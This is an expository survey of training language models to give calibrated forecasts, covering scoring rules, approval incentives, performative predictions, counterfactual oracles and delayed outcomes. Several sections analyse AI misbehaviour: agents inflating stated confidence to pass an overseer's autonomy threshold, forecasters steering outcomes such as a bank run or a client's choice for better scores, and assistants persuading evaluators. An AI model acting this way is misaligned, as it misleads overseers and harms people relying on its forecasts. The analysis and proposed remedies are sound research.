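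Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that training Llama-3-8B on the log score substantially improved its calibration, including on tasks it had not trained on. Before training, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.35. Using the agreement among repeated answers to the same question as the confidence estimate gave an ECE of 0.11 without any training, but requires many answers per question.

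Damani and colleagues, a competing team, applied a Brier version of this approach to their own HotpotQA model for comparison. Accuracy held at 62.0% and the ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but the AUC was only 0.53, so the model had mostly learned to state something close to its average accuracy. They suspect that their starting model, already trained on right-or-wrong rewards, varied its outputs too little to learn much more. Training the answer and the confidence together may also help each improve the other.

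### Long texts and several answers

A biography or a medical explanation contains many claims, so it can't be scored against a single correct answer. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) address this case in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They define a text as calibrated if it enables its readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They first trained Llama 2 7B to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". They then had a simulated reader answer questions from the text alone, and used a proper score of the reader's probabilities as the model's reward. The resulting texts were significantly better calibrated than those of models trained only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. However, the reward depends on how the simulated reader interprets words. If it takes "probably" to mean 60% and human readers take it to mean 80%, the model learns to use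 the word for 60% chances, which people will overestimate.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the RLCR group, returns to short answers and trains a model to list *K* different ones in a single output, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. With three answers, an answer whose chance of being correct is *p* contributes (2*p* + *p*²)/3 in expectation if the model is honest, so the best output is the three most likely answers with their true probabilities. This gives a stronger incentive to include unlikely answers than the *p*² of the original method, since a guess with a 10% chance adds 0.07 on average instead of 0.01.

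On medical cases where several diagnoses could be acceptable, the new method gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses among three, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from an RLCR model. The accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%, perhaps partly because the reward does not depend on the order of the list. On programming tasks the first answer improved too, from 27% to 48%, so this loss is not inevitable. The model wrote half as much text on those tasks. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for the whole set of answers. The new method is useful to a doctor who will test for all three diagnoses, but perhaps not to a patient who asks for the most likely one.

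### Transfer from forecasting to factual questions

If a model learned a general habit of checking how much it knows, practice on news events should also make its confidence more accurate on factual questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, the OpenForecaster paper, reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions reduced its hallucinations on SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts. This is some evidence of a general habit, because no SimpleQA question was about the future. But a model can also hallucinate less by declining to answer more often, so the result does not establish that its probabilities became accurate.

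RLCR tests transfer in more detail, though from one kind of factual question to others. The six tests in the table above include SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by experts. The average ECE of 0.21 is less than half that of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, but stated confidence and accuracy still differ by about 21 percentage points on average.

Some of this transfer may be a general lowering of confidence, which helps on any test where the model is overconfident. A single test can also be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, every method answered about 90% correctly, so the model that always claimed 85% to 100% confidence looked well calibrated by coincidence. A good test of transfer should therefore include both easy and hard questions and measure whether confidence is higher for right answers.

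### What happens when approval enters the reward

Developers of general assistants seldom train on a proper score alone. They also want people to like the answers, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite evidence that reward models trained on human ratings favour answers with high stated confidence. Suppose approval pays *w*_A per unit of stated confidence and the Brier penalty has a weight of *w*_C. The part of the expected reward that depends on the report is

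$$w_Aq-w_C(q-p)^2,$$

and setting its slope to zero gives the best report:

$$q=p+\frac{w_A}{2w_C},\quad\text{cut off at 1}.$$

If *w*_A is 0.2 and *w*_C is 1, a model with a credence of 70% should report 80%. A developer who knows the weights can subtract the 10 points, except at the top of the scale, where every credence above 90% leads to a report of 100%. Under the log score, the shift is roughly *w*_A*p*(1 − *p*)/*w*_C, which is 5 points at a credence of 50% and 0.2 points at 99%.

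*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) builds a broader claim on this calculation. The paper considers an agent that may act without permission only if its stated confidence is high enough, such as a coding agent that may change a program on its own if it reports at least 90% confidence. Lovén, Do and colleagues claim that if some tasks exceed such an agent's reliable competence, it cannot be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous all at once.

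The claim is true almost by definition. An agent that honestly reports 60% does not pass a 90% threshold, whatever its incentives. The threshold exists to stop such actions, so this is not a failure of oversight. The result also requires the report to match the agent's credence on every task. Suppose half the tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have 55%. An agent that always reports 75% is calibrated in the usual sense, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, and it passes a 70% threshold on every task, including those with a 55% chance of success. Lovén and colleagues point this out themselves, and it is a good reason not to rely on the ECE to decide when an agent may act alone.

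Their analysis of incentives has more content. If permission to act is worth *w*_A and the threshold is *t*, an agent below the threshold gains by reporting exactly *t* whenever

$$w_A>w_C(t-p)^2.$$

With a ratio *w*_A/*w*_C of 0.04, agents exaggerate by up to 20 points. At a threshold of 90%, agents with credences between 70% and 90% all report 90%, while an agent with a credence of 65% reports it honestly. The abstract attributes such distortions to "non-affine" incentives, meaning those that are not linear in the report. This is too narrow. The linear case above and the paper's own appendix both show that a strictly proper score is no longer strictly proper once it is combined with any incentive that varies with the report alone, however smoothly.

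The overseer can still make the right decisions, even though the reports are wrong for many tasks. In the example, a threshold of 90% grants permission to exactly the agents whose true credence is at least 70%, so an overseer who wants 70% should ask for 90%. Lovén and colleagues prove that this works when the overseer knows the weights and all tasks have the same stakes, as long as the raised threshold does not exceed 100%.

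A more limiting assumption is that permission to act is never bad for the agent, even if the action fails. A developer could instead reward approved actions according to their outcome. With a threshold of 70%, an approved success might earn 0.3 and an approved failure lose 0.7. The expected reward is *p* − 0.7, which is positive only for agents that deserve approval. This reward is the payoff of the ticket from the betting construction at a price of 0.7, so adding it to the Brier score keeps the total strictly proper and removes the reason to exaggerate. The proof of the distortion does not cover such rewards because they depend on the outcome as well as the report.

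The experiment by Lovén and colleagues provides little evidence about training, because it never changed any model's weights. For each of 100 tasks, they drew up to 32 answers from a model and used the answer key to select the one with the highest combined reward. They did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Because the models' stated confidence was almost always 100%, they used the average probability of the words in the answer instead. With 32 answers and a large bonus for passing the threshold, the Brier score of the selected answers was 0.113 worse than without the bonus. On the hard tasks, 65.8% of the selected answers fell just above a threshold of 70%, compared with 18.6% without selection. A rule that rewards passing a threshold will naturally select answers that pass it. All five of their predictions held in all three models, but they disclose that they revised two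 of the tests after first fixing them.

They also propose a remedy that resembles the separation in *Rewarding Doubt*. One part of the system chooses the action, and a critic trained only on the calibration score reports the confidence. The critic's reward doesn't depend on whether the overseer approves, so training gives it no incentive to exaggerate. The critic needs the same information as the part that acts, and its errors matter most near the threshold, where a small one can let through an action that the overseer meant to stop.

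## When the report changes the outcome

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 90% may frighten enough of them to cause the run. Such a forecast is a performative prediction, meaning that publishing it changes the probability of the event. The guarantee for proper scoring rules does not cover such cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that nobody involved could influence the event.

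The bank example comes from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). In their version, the probability of a run depends on the forecast, and the two are equal at 10%, 60% and 90%. These three reports are self-consistent, meaning that a run has the stated probability after the report is published. Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as their standard of honesty because a forecaster that understands its own influence can't believe any other number after reporting it.

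### Why exaggeration can pay

In a simpler case, a report *r* makes the event's probability *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*r*. The only self-consistent report is 60%. Both parts of the expected Brier penalty, *p*(1 − *p*) for uncertainty and (*r* − *p*)² for misreporting, now depend on the report.

| Report | Probability of the event after the report | Penalty for uncertainty | Penalty for misreporting | Total |
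|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The total is 0.3 − 0.1*r*, so it falls as the report rises. A forecaster that claims certainty is wrong by 20 percentage points but still does better than an honest one, because its claim makes the event easier to predict. The added predictability lowers the total by 0.08, while the error raises it by only 0.04.

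By the same calculation, a report of 10% in the bank example is self-consistent and has an expected penalty of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain raises its probability to about 95% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.054, the lowest of any report. A forecaster that chooses the report with the best expected score will therefore announce a run, even if causing one is not its goal.

### How far the best report is from the truth

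Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem affects every strictly proper score. Let *f*(*r*) be the event's probability after a report *r*. In the tangent construction, the expected score is then *G*(*r*) + *G*′(*r*)(*f*(*r*) − *r*). At the best report, unless that is 0 or 1, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

$$r-f(r)=f'(r)\,\frac{G'(r)}{G''(r)}.$$

The left side is the error in the report, and *f*′(*r*) on the right is the forecaster's influence, the number of points by which the probability moves when the report moves by one point. The error is zero only if the influence is zero at exactly that report or the curve *G* is flat there. For the Brier and log scores, *G* is flat at 50%. Either would be a coincidence, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if *f* is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report between 0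 and 1 is self-consistent is zero.

The formula also implies that if the influence never exceeds *L*, the error is at most 0.5*L* under the Brier score and about 0.22*L* under the log score. For the influence of 0.5 in the example, these limits are 25 and 11 percentage points. The error in the example is also smaller under the log score, where the best report is 82% and the event then has a probability of 71%. When *L* is below 1, the best report's distance from the self-consistent report is at most these limits divided by 1 − *L*. In simulations with two outcomes, the worst cases reached the limits for influences up to 0.5.

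Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the Brier score. The average distance between the reported and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, roughly the distance when one probability is 7 percentage points too high and another is 7 points too low. The influences in these simulations were random and often strong, and nobody had estimated them from real forecasts. A forecast has practically no influence on a football result or tomorrow's temperature, so the error in those cases is also practically zero.

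For yes-or-no questions, a different score can make the error as small as the developer likes. With *G*(*r*) = e^(*Kr*), the ratio *G*′/*G*″ is 1/*K* everywhere, so *K* = 50 keeps the error within one percentage point for influences up to 0.5. But this score penalizes a small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily at a probability of two thirds as at one half, and a model trained on it would learn little about events with probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with such a tight guarantee has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

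Even an accurate forecaster may have a reason to steer the outcome. If several reports are self-consistent, the exponential score gives the highest reward to the highest report, which in the bank example is a 90% chance of a run. Reversing the curve favors the lowest report instead, but then the developer has to know in advance which outcome is desirable.

### Forecasts that guide a choice

A forecast can also change the outcome by changing its reader's decision. Suppose a company can afford to test only one of two compounds, and its adviser believes that compound A has a 50% chance of success and compound B a 25% chance. The company will test whichever has the higher forecast and pay the adviser by the log score. If the adviser reports honestly, the company tests A and the adviser's expected score is −0.69. If the adviser instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company tests B, whose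 result is easier to predict because it will probably fail, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The lie about A doesn't lower the score because A is never tested. The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm that Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what kinds of accuracy a client can reward if the client always follows the adviser's recommendation. They prove that if the payment never favours a bad recommendation, it can strictly reward accuracy only about the recommended action's average value. Paying for accuracy about any other detail, such as the probability of a particular side effect, would favour actions for which that detail is easy to predict.

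Their remedy is to sell shares in the project to the adviser at a range of prices. For a trial worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, these shares are the tickets from the betting construction, and they can give the same payoff as the RLCR reward. An honest adviser then expects 0.25 from A and 0.06 from B, and so recommends A. The drawback is that the client must put a value on every possible outcome. Hudson considers this especially hard for general AI systems, whose developers would have to specify human values.

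A client can avoid this by choosing partly at random. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes the usual correction, which divides the score by the probability of the chosen action. If the company tests the favoured compound 95% of the time and the other 5%, it multiplies the favoured compound's score by 1/0.95 and the other's by 20. The adviser's expected payment is then the sum of the expected scores for both compounds, regardless of which one the adviser makes look better, so the adviser does best by reporting honestly on both. But the company must actually test the worse compound one time in twenty. Few clients would do this if the worse option were a dangerous operation, and choosing it less often makes the scores noisier.

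### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads. In this design, called the counterfactual oracle, a random draw hides a small share of the forecasts, and an automated system scores them once the outcome is known. People read the other forecasts, which earn no reward. The forecaster doesn't know which kind it is making, so it does best by giving the probability that the event would have if nobody read the forecast. This is random auditing with the added condition that the audited forecasts stay secret.

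The resulting forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. Suppose the event in the simple case above has a 40% chance if nobody reads the report. The oracle reports 40%, people read it, and the probability rises to 50%. In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, and each published prediction raised or lowered the company's profit. For a company that would have earned 6 on its own, publishing a prediction of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent prediction, which would have matched the profit after publication, was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

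This gap is useful when the report is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating prophecies. If a regulator learns that a bank would probably fail without intervention, the regulator can intervene. Someone who wants to know what will happen after the report is published needs a different method.

The design also has drawbacks. If the draw hides 1% of forecasts, the forecaster learns from only one question in a hundred, and in those cases people must decide without the forecast. They can't ask a second forecaster, because the first could anticipate this and predict what happens when people read the second forecast. Questions about actions are harder still, because to learn whether a treatment works, doctors must give it even when they haven't seen the forecast.

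### Scoring competitors against each other

Hudson's method lets people read every forecast. At least two forecasters predict what would happen under each available action. After the client acts, each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others. An action that makes the outcome easier to predict raises everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the client towards it.

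In the compound example, suppose the company relies on the most favourable forecast for each compound, and both forecasters falsely report 20% for A. The company then tests B, and because the forecasters are equally accurate about B, both receive zero. If one switches to an honest 50%, the company tests A instead. The honest forecaster then expects to gain 0.22 at the other's expense, so the shared lie is not stable. Hudson proves that when forecasters compete in this way, the client takes the best action in every equilibrium, and every forecaster is honest about that action. He also proves that a scoring method that treats all outcomes alike can achieve this only if the scores add up to zero.

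The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, so it does not cover competitors with different information. Forecasters also have little reason to be precise about actions the client is sure to reject. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but not about their dishes. A forecaster can still influence what the professor orders, because predicting a disappointing meal leads the professor to choose something cheap.

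Hudson tested the method on artificial decisions with eight actions and eight outcomes, training the models to exploit their influence. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the action the client took but less accurate about the actions overall, and the client's results stopped improving early. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving. In some runs, the competitors were two versions of the same network with different random parts switched off, so the method worked with modest disagreement. The test involved no language models or real events.

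Competition can create a new problem when forecasters report more than once. In a prediction market that pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, an expert who expects more information later may do better by staying silent or misleading the others at first. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) shows that giving later forecasts less weight can usually restore the incentive to report honestly right away. Hudson's forecasters report only once per decision, so they face this problem only if the client consults them repeatedly.

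### Training only on events that are over

Today's forecasting models are trained on resolved questions, which offer a simpler protection. The outcome was on record before the model wrote its forecast, so the forecast could not change it. Training therefore never reinforced influencing an event to earn a higher reward.

Training on live, published forecasts could remove this protection, depending on the algorithm. In the simple case, suppose an ordinary policy gradient tries reports of 60% and 100% on many separate events. The average penalties are 0.24 and 0.20, so training makes the exaggerated report more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with adjusting the reported number directly to fit each recorded outcome, which treats the outcome as unaffected by the report and moves the report towards the observed frequency. If a model starts by reporting 100%, the event happens 80%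 of the time, so the report moves to 80%. The frequency then falls to 70%, and the process continues until the report and the frequency both reach 60%.

Such a model does not choose reports for their influence, but it can still do harm. In the bank example, fitting each new forecast to the frequency that the last one produced moves a starting forecast of 55% down to 10% and one of 65% up to 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but whether the bank probably survives depends on where the forecasts happened to start.

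A model trained only on settled events may also steer once people read its forecasts. In training, reporting what the evidence supports would earn the same rewards as reporting whatever number has the best expected score, because the two habits give the same answer on settled events. They give different answers only when the model is in use and can tell that its report affects the outcome. In the simple case, the first habit then leads to a report of 60% and the second to a report of 100%. Hudson lists this failure of generalisation among the ways steering could arise without being rewarded in training, along with models that search through possible reports and pick the one with the best expected score.

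Training on settled events may also not be enough to remove the habit of steering. Hudson took models that had already learned to steer the client's choice and continued training them with updates that ignored how their forecasts affected that choice. This imitates training on historical data. Steering declined, but it declined faster and further when two differing versions of the model competed.

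Developers can also reintroduce the incentive to influence outcomes after training. Suppose they publish forecasts from several models, each on its own set of questions, and keep the model with the best record. This favours models whose forecasts made events more predictable, even if every model was trained only on past events.

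## When the outcome arrives too late to train on

Suppose developers ask a model in October 2026 whether a certain country will leave a trade bloc within ten years. The question gives them one outcome to train on, and if the country stays, they won't have it until 2036, long after they have replaced the model. Asking 10,000 such questions would give them more outcomes but wouldn't make them arrive any sooner, and a single war or recession could decide many of them at once. Practising on events after the knowledge cutoff doesn't solve this, because in October 2026 a model whose training text ends in June 2024 can practise on forecasts at most 28 months ahead.

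Waiting for an outcome is a different problem from teaching a model to value a distant reward. A forecaster makes one report, and the training algorithm can use the score whenever it arrives, so the model doesn't need to value distant rewards. An agent that runs a business has to give up money now for profit later, and training has to identify which of its many decisions produced the profit. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) studies this second problem in a business simulation, where the later days run immediately and nobody has to wait for the outcome. The business restarts four times from the same saved morning, with the same history and the same future random events, so that differences in the results come from the agent's decisions. But if good results are rare, all four attempts may fail and get the same right-or-wrong reward, which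 leaves the update with no difference to learn from.

Developers often discount later rewards when training agents, but discounting forecast scores in the same way can make a proper score improper. Suppose the reward shrinks by 10% for each year before the question resolves, and the question resolves after two years if the country leaves and after ten if it stays. A "yes" then counts for 0.81 of the full score and a "no" for 0.35. By the earlier formula for scores whose weight depends on the outcome, a forecaster with a credence of 30% does best by reporting 50%. Applying the same discount to both outcomes would keep the score proper.

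### Updating the model when each question resolves

Developers can wait for outcomes that arrive within days. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on questions that were still open. At 20:00 each evening, its system issued 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85°F. The model searched the web and made four separate forecasts for each question, and the system saved the forecasts and the searches behind them. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looked up the outcomes, computed the negative Brier scores and updated the model with GRPO.

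The outcome can't leak into a forecast made before the event, because nobody knows it yet. In live training, a model could steer some outcomes, which it can't do once an event is settled, but an unpublished forecast of the weather in Dallas doesn't affect the weather.

Even one day was often too short. On average, the system could not retrieve an outcome for 35.65% of the questions at the scheduled time, because sources published late or organisers postponed events, and it discarded these questions. Waiting one more evening would have reduced the share of missing outcomes to 20%. As with the unreported drug failures, discarding questions biases the forecasts if one answer takes longer to appear than the other.

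Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days, or roughly 2,600 resolved questions at this rate of loss. They then tested the version saved after each day on the same set of new questions. Their charts show accuracy, Brier score and ECE generally improving from day to day. This is encouraging for so little training, but all the test questions came from a single day. The models could also search for betting odds, so part of the gain may come from learning to find and repeat them.

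A second test, also on one day, used other question formats and relatively easy questions. One model's overall score rose from 13.6 to 34.5 out of 100, another's rose from 0 to 43.7, and the third's fell from 55.0 to 52.1. The model that began at 0 had mostly failed to follow the required answer format, so its gain is weak evidence of better forecasting. Han and colleagues write that GRPO normalised the rewards within each group of four. If this included dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, longer training could push the forecasts towards 0% and 100%.

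#### Learning from an older model's answers

By the time a late outcome arrives, the model has changed somewhat since it wrote the answer, but the policy gradient assumes that the current model produced it. To correct for this, an algorithm can multiply each update by the probability that the current model gives the answer, divided by the probability that the older version gave it. If the older version gave an answer 20% of the time and the current one gives it 2% of the time, the algorithm multiplies the update by 0.1.

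This correction becomes very noisy for long answers because the ratio is a product over all the tokens. If the current model makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more likely, the ratio is about 21,000. Algorithms therefore usually limit the ratios, which brings back some of the error. *FutureWorld* describes no correction for outdated versions, though a delay of one day probably matters little.

Experiments on longer lags measure them in training updates rather than calendar time. The delays come from computing schedules or from deliberately reusing old answers.

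- In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing older answers slowed the early part of training.
- *DORA* (2026) capped the lag at three versions. Answers from the current version were right 58.9% of the time and those one version old 55.6%, but the gap disappeared when the comparison used problems of equal difficulty. This concerns the quality of the old answers and not how well a model learns from them.
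- *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested a staleness setting of 1,024, at which the model keeps learning from the same old answers over many updates. With loose limits on the ratios, a mathematics model improved at first and then collapsed.
- A method in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids the ratios altogether. Its accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% as the delay between synchronisations grew from 8 to 128 updates.

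A lag of weeks within one training run looks manageable, but a lag of ten years does not, because the developers would be training a successor on text that it would almost never write. They could ask the successor to make its own forecast from articles from 2026, but its training text may already contain the outcome.

### Scoring against a later forecast or a market price

Developers can shorten the wait by scoring a report against a better-informed forecast made after one year instead of the outcome after ten. Let *T* be the later forecast, which is still unknown when the model reports *q*. The expected squared error is

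$$\mathbb{E}[(q-T)^2]=\operatorname{Var}(T)+\big(q-\mathbb{E}[T]\big)^2.$$

The report affects only the second term, so the best report is the average value the model expects the later forecast to take. This average equals the model's credence only if the model expects the later forecast to be unbiased.

In the trade-bloc example, suppose the model's credence is 30% and there is an election next year. A party that wants to leave has a 25% chance of winning. If it wins, the later forecast will be 90%, and otherwise it will be 10%. The average is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%, so the honest report is best. The later forecast is also a less noisy target than the outcome, with a variance of 0.12 compared with 0.21. But if alarming news leads the later forecaster to always add 10 points, the best report becomes 40%.

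Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) prove the general result in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, where they call the substitute for the outcome a proxy. In their model, the forecaster knows the true probability, and the quadratic score with a proxy is strictly proper exactly when the proxy's expected value equals that probability. The proxy can be wrong on every question as long as its errors average to zero. The choice of score also matters, because with absolute distance as the penalty, the best report is the median of the later forecast, which is 10% in the example.

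A proxy that is unbiased over many questions can still be biased from the forecaster's point of view. Suppose the model has noticed a clause in the treaty that makes leaving very hard. Its credence is 10%, but it expects nobody else to notice the clause within the year. It still expects the later forecast to average 30%, so it does best by reporting 30%. The quicker reward gives the model no reason to report what the later forecaster won't have learned, which may be the most valuable part of its forecast.

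Developers could also ask the question every year and score each forecast against the next one, with only the last forecast scored against the outcome. Small errors would then add up. If each published forecast is 2 points higher than the best available report, the first forecaster's target is 18 points too high after nine steps. If one model writes the whole series, it can avoid nearly all penalties by repeating the same number every year until the last.

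#### How well a crowd forecast replaces the outcome

Witkowski and colleagues tested a proxy for the outcome that is built from other people's forecasts and is available immediately. A plain average of those forecasts would be biased toward 50%. In their example, a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability. Two forecasters each see one private flip land heads, and each correctly gives the next flip a 68% chance of heads. Someone who knew about both flips would say 76%. The researchers therefore pushed the average *m* away from 50%, using *m*²/(*m*² + (1 − *m*)²), which turns 70% into about 84%.

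The data came from a forecasting tournament for the United States intelligence community, with 98 usable questions about world politics. The researchers tested the proxy on 210 pairs of forecasters. They estimated that after 30 questions it identified the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than outcome-based scores, presumably because single outcomes are noisy.

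That is a good result for a score that can be computed before the outcome is known, but the experiment tested the proxy as a measure of accuracy, not as an incentive. The forecasters weren't trying to match the crowd, whereas a model trained on this reward would learn to do so. If the crowd consisted of copies of that model, they could all get perfect scores, whatever they believed, by agreeing on 0%, 50% or 100%, the three averages that the formula leaves unchanged.

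#### Market prices as targets

A prediction market supplies a new forecast whenever people trade. A "yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens, so traders who think the price is too low can expect to profit by buying. For this reason, Levy treated market prices as the best approximation to the unknown true probabilities when not training on outcomes. Xu and colleagues describe using prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance. The bias comes from thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes. A price series also supplies many targets before the event, whereas a single outcome gives little information about which search or reasoning step helped.

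Suppose market prices typically miss the true probability by 5 points. Their mean squared error as training targets is then 0.0025, compared with 0.21 for the outcome of an event with a 30% chance. A model that is still 20 points off therefore learns much faster from prices than from outcomes. Once it is as accurate as the market, further training on prices teaches it the market's errors. This favours training on prices first and outcomes afterwards, but ten-year questions don't have outcomes yet for the second stage. Training on popular questions may also teach a model with web access to look for a published forecast, which won't help on questions that nobody has discussed.

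Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, likewise warn that a model trained only on market forecasts will have difficulty surpassing the market, and they recommend using prices alongside outcomes. In one earlier scheme they describe for combining the two, if the market price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast between 60% and 75% counted as correct. If the range for a "no" also begins at the market price, the scheme rewards copying the market, because a forecast of 60% counts as correct whatever happens.

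Prediction market prices are least reliable for distant events. Suppose "yes" shares in an almost impossible event cost 10 cents. To correct the price, a trader has to buy "no" shares for 90 cents each and wait ten years to receive 100 cents, a return of about 1.1% a year. If a savings account pays 4%, the wrong price can persist unless the market pays interest on the stake.

### Simulating the consequences

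Developers can simulate the consequences of an answer instead of waiting for them. In the *RLHS* shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, evaluators rated the assistant's advice after seeing a simulated result. In one version, customers learned only about the product they had bought, which is closer to real life. In another, they learned everything about all the options.

The method depends on keeping the simulated outcome independent of what the assistant said. If evaluators have to imagine the future themselves, the assistant can persuade them to imagine a better one. When the outcome instead comes from a simulator with no access to the conversation, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating how well things will turn out, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

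The researchers also tested the trained models with 200 people. Participants shopped for items with hidden features in ten scenarios and rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
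| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants equally at first, so immediate ratings could not have revealed the difference between them. The participants followed assigned requirements and read prewritten replies, but their judgements were those of real people, whereas the training results were simulated. Some of the improvement also carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. The average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with simulated hindsight and fell to 0.43 with immediate ratings.

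The shopping simulation used a table listing every product's true features. No such table exists for a ten-year forecast about the trade bloc in 2036, so the simulator has to generate the outcome itself. If its simulated country leaves in half of all runs, a report of 50% has the lowest expected Brier penalty, whatever the forecaster's own credence. Simulation then amounts to a proxy score that compares the report with the simulator's forecast instead of the event. It removes the reward for persuasion, but a model can learn the simulator's regular mistakes just as it learns a grader's. Liang and colleagues note that a simple simulation may not capture complicated causes over a long period.

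### Short-term indicators for long-term questions

A long-term question often has early signs. Within two years, the country might hold a referendum on leaving the bloc. Developers can train on the referendum question with an ordinary proper score and a real outcome, then use the forecast to answer the ten-year question:

$$P(\text{leave})=P(\text{leave}\mid\text{vote})\,P(\text{vote})+P(\text{leave}\mid\text{no vote})\,P(\text{no vote}).$$

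Using an indicator adds a new source of error, because developers must estimate how the indicator relates to the event. Suppose the model gives the referendum a 60% chance. If countries leave in 80% of cases with a referendum and 10% of cases without one, the chance of leaving is 52%. If the true figure for cases with a referendum is 50% instead of 80%, the chance is 34%. Even a perfect forecast of the referendum can't correct this error, and developers would need past cases with known outcomes to estimate the link. The score also gives the model no reason to reveal anything that affects the final outcome but not the indicator, such as a plan to leave by a vote in parliament.

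The danger grows if the model also gives advice and earns a reward based on the indicator. A company that judges drugs by whether they shrink tumours within six months may favour one that does so but doesn't help patients live longer.

A looser version of the idea is to train on many unrelated short-term questions and hope that the skill carries over to long-term ones. Some of it probably does, since a model that has learned to start from how often similar events happen, and to avoid certainty when it knows little, should benefit over any period. But a habit that works well over short periods can fail over long ones. If an event has a 1% chance of happening in any month, predicting that it won't happen is right 99% of the time over one month but only about 30% of the time over ten years.

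Small errors also grow with the horizon. A model that puts the monthly chance at 0.5% instead of the correct 1% will put the ten-year chance at 45%, which is 25 points too low. On a one-month question, the same mistake raises its Brier score by an average of only 0.000025. That difference would reach twice its standard error only after more than 6,000 independent one-month questions, so even extensive short-term training might not correct the mistake.

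There is only weak evidence that forecasting skill over weeks carries over to years. *FutureWorld* tested forecasts one day ahead, and the five-score comparison used horizons of 7 to 90 days. The single-date version of AlphaBet fell furthest behind on forecasts more than two weeks ahead, so even a modest change in horizon can affect performance.

To test directly whether training on short-term questions improves long-term forecasts, developers would need a model that knows nothing about the last ten years. They could train one only on text from before October 2016, ask it ten-year questions and score the answers immediately. It would forecast less accurately than current models because it would have less text to learn from, but they could still train it on one-month questions from late 2016 and measure whether its ten-year forecasts also improved.

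## Judgement by future experts or stronger models

Unlike the trade-bloc question, which will have an answer in 2036, some questions have no scheduled event that will settle them, such as whether an idea for a proof is sound or whether a program contains a flaw that nobody has found. Developers can record the model's report on such a question now and score it later against the verdict of a judge with more time, better tools or greater ability. Because the verdict replaces the outcome, the model's best report under a proper score is its credence that the judge will say "yes". How close this is to its credence in the claim itself depends on how often the judge is wrong, and in what way.

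### Forecasting what a slow panel would conclude

Suppose a company wants to know which of 50,000 programs are safe to install. A panel of three security engineers needs a day to examine one program, so panels can't examine them all. The company could use their time as follows:

1. For each program, the model states the probability that a panel would call it safe.
2. A random draw, which depends on neither the program nor the report, selects one program in fifty.
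3. A panel examines each selected program without seeing the model's report, then votes.
4. The company scores the report against the vote and updates the model.

Because the programs to be judged are drawn at random, an honest report is still the model's best choice for every program. The draw also produces about 1,000 verdicts, about as many as the events AlphaBet trained on. The company gets forecasts for the other 49,000 programs immediately. The engineers shouldn't read the model's reasoning, since a persuasive argument could sway their votes.

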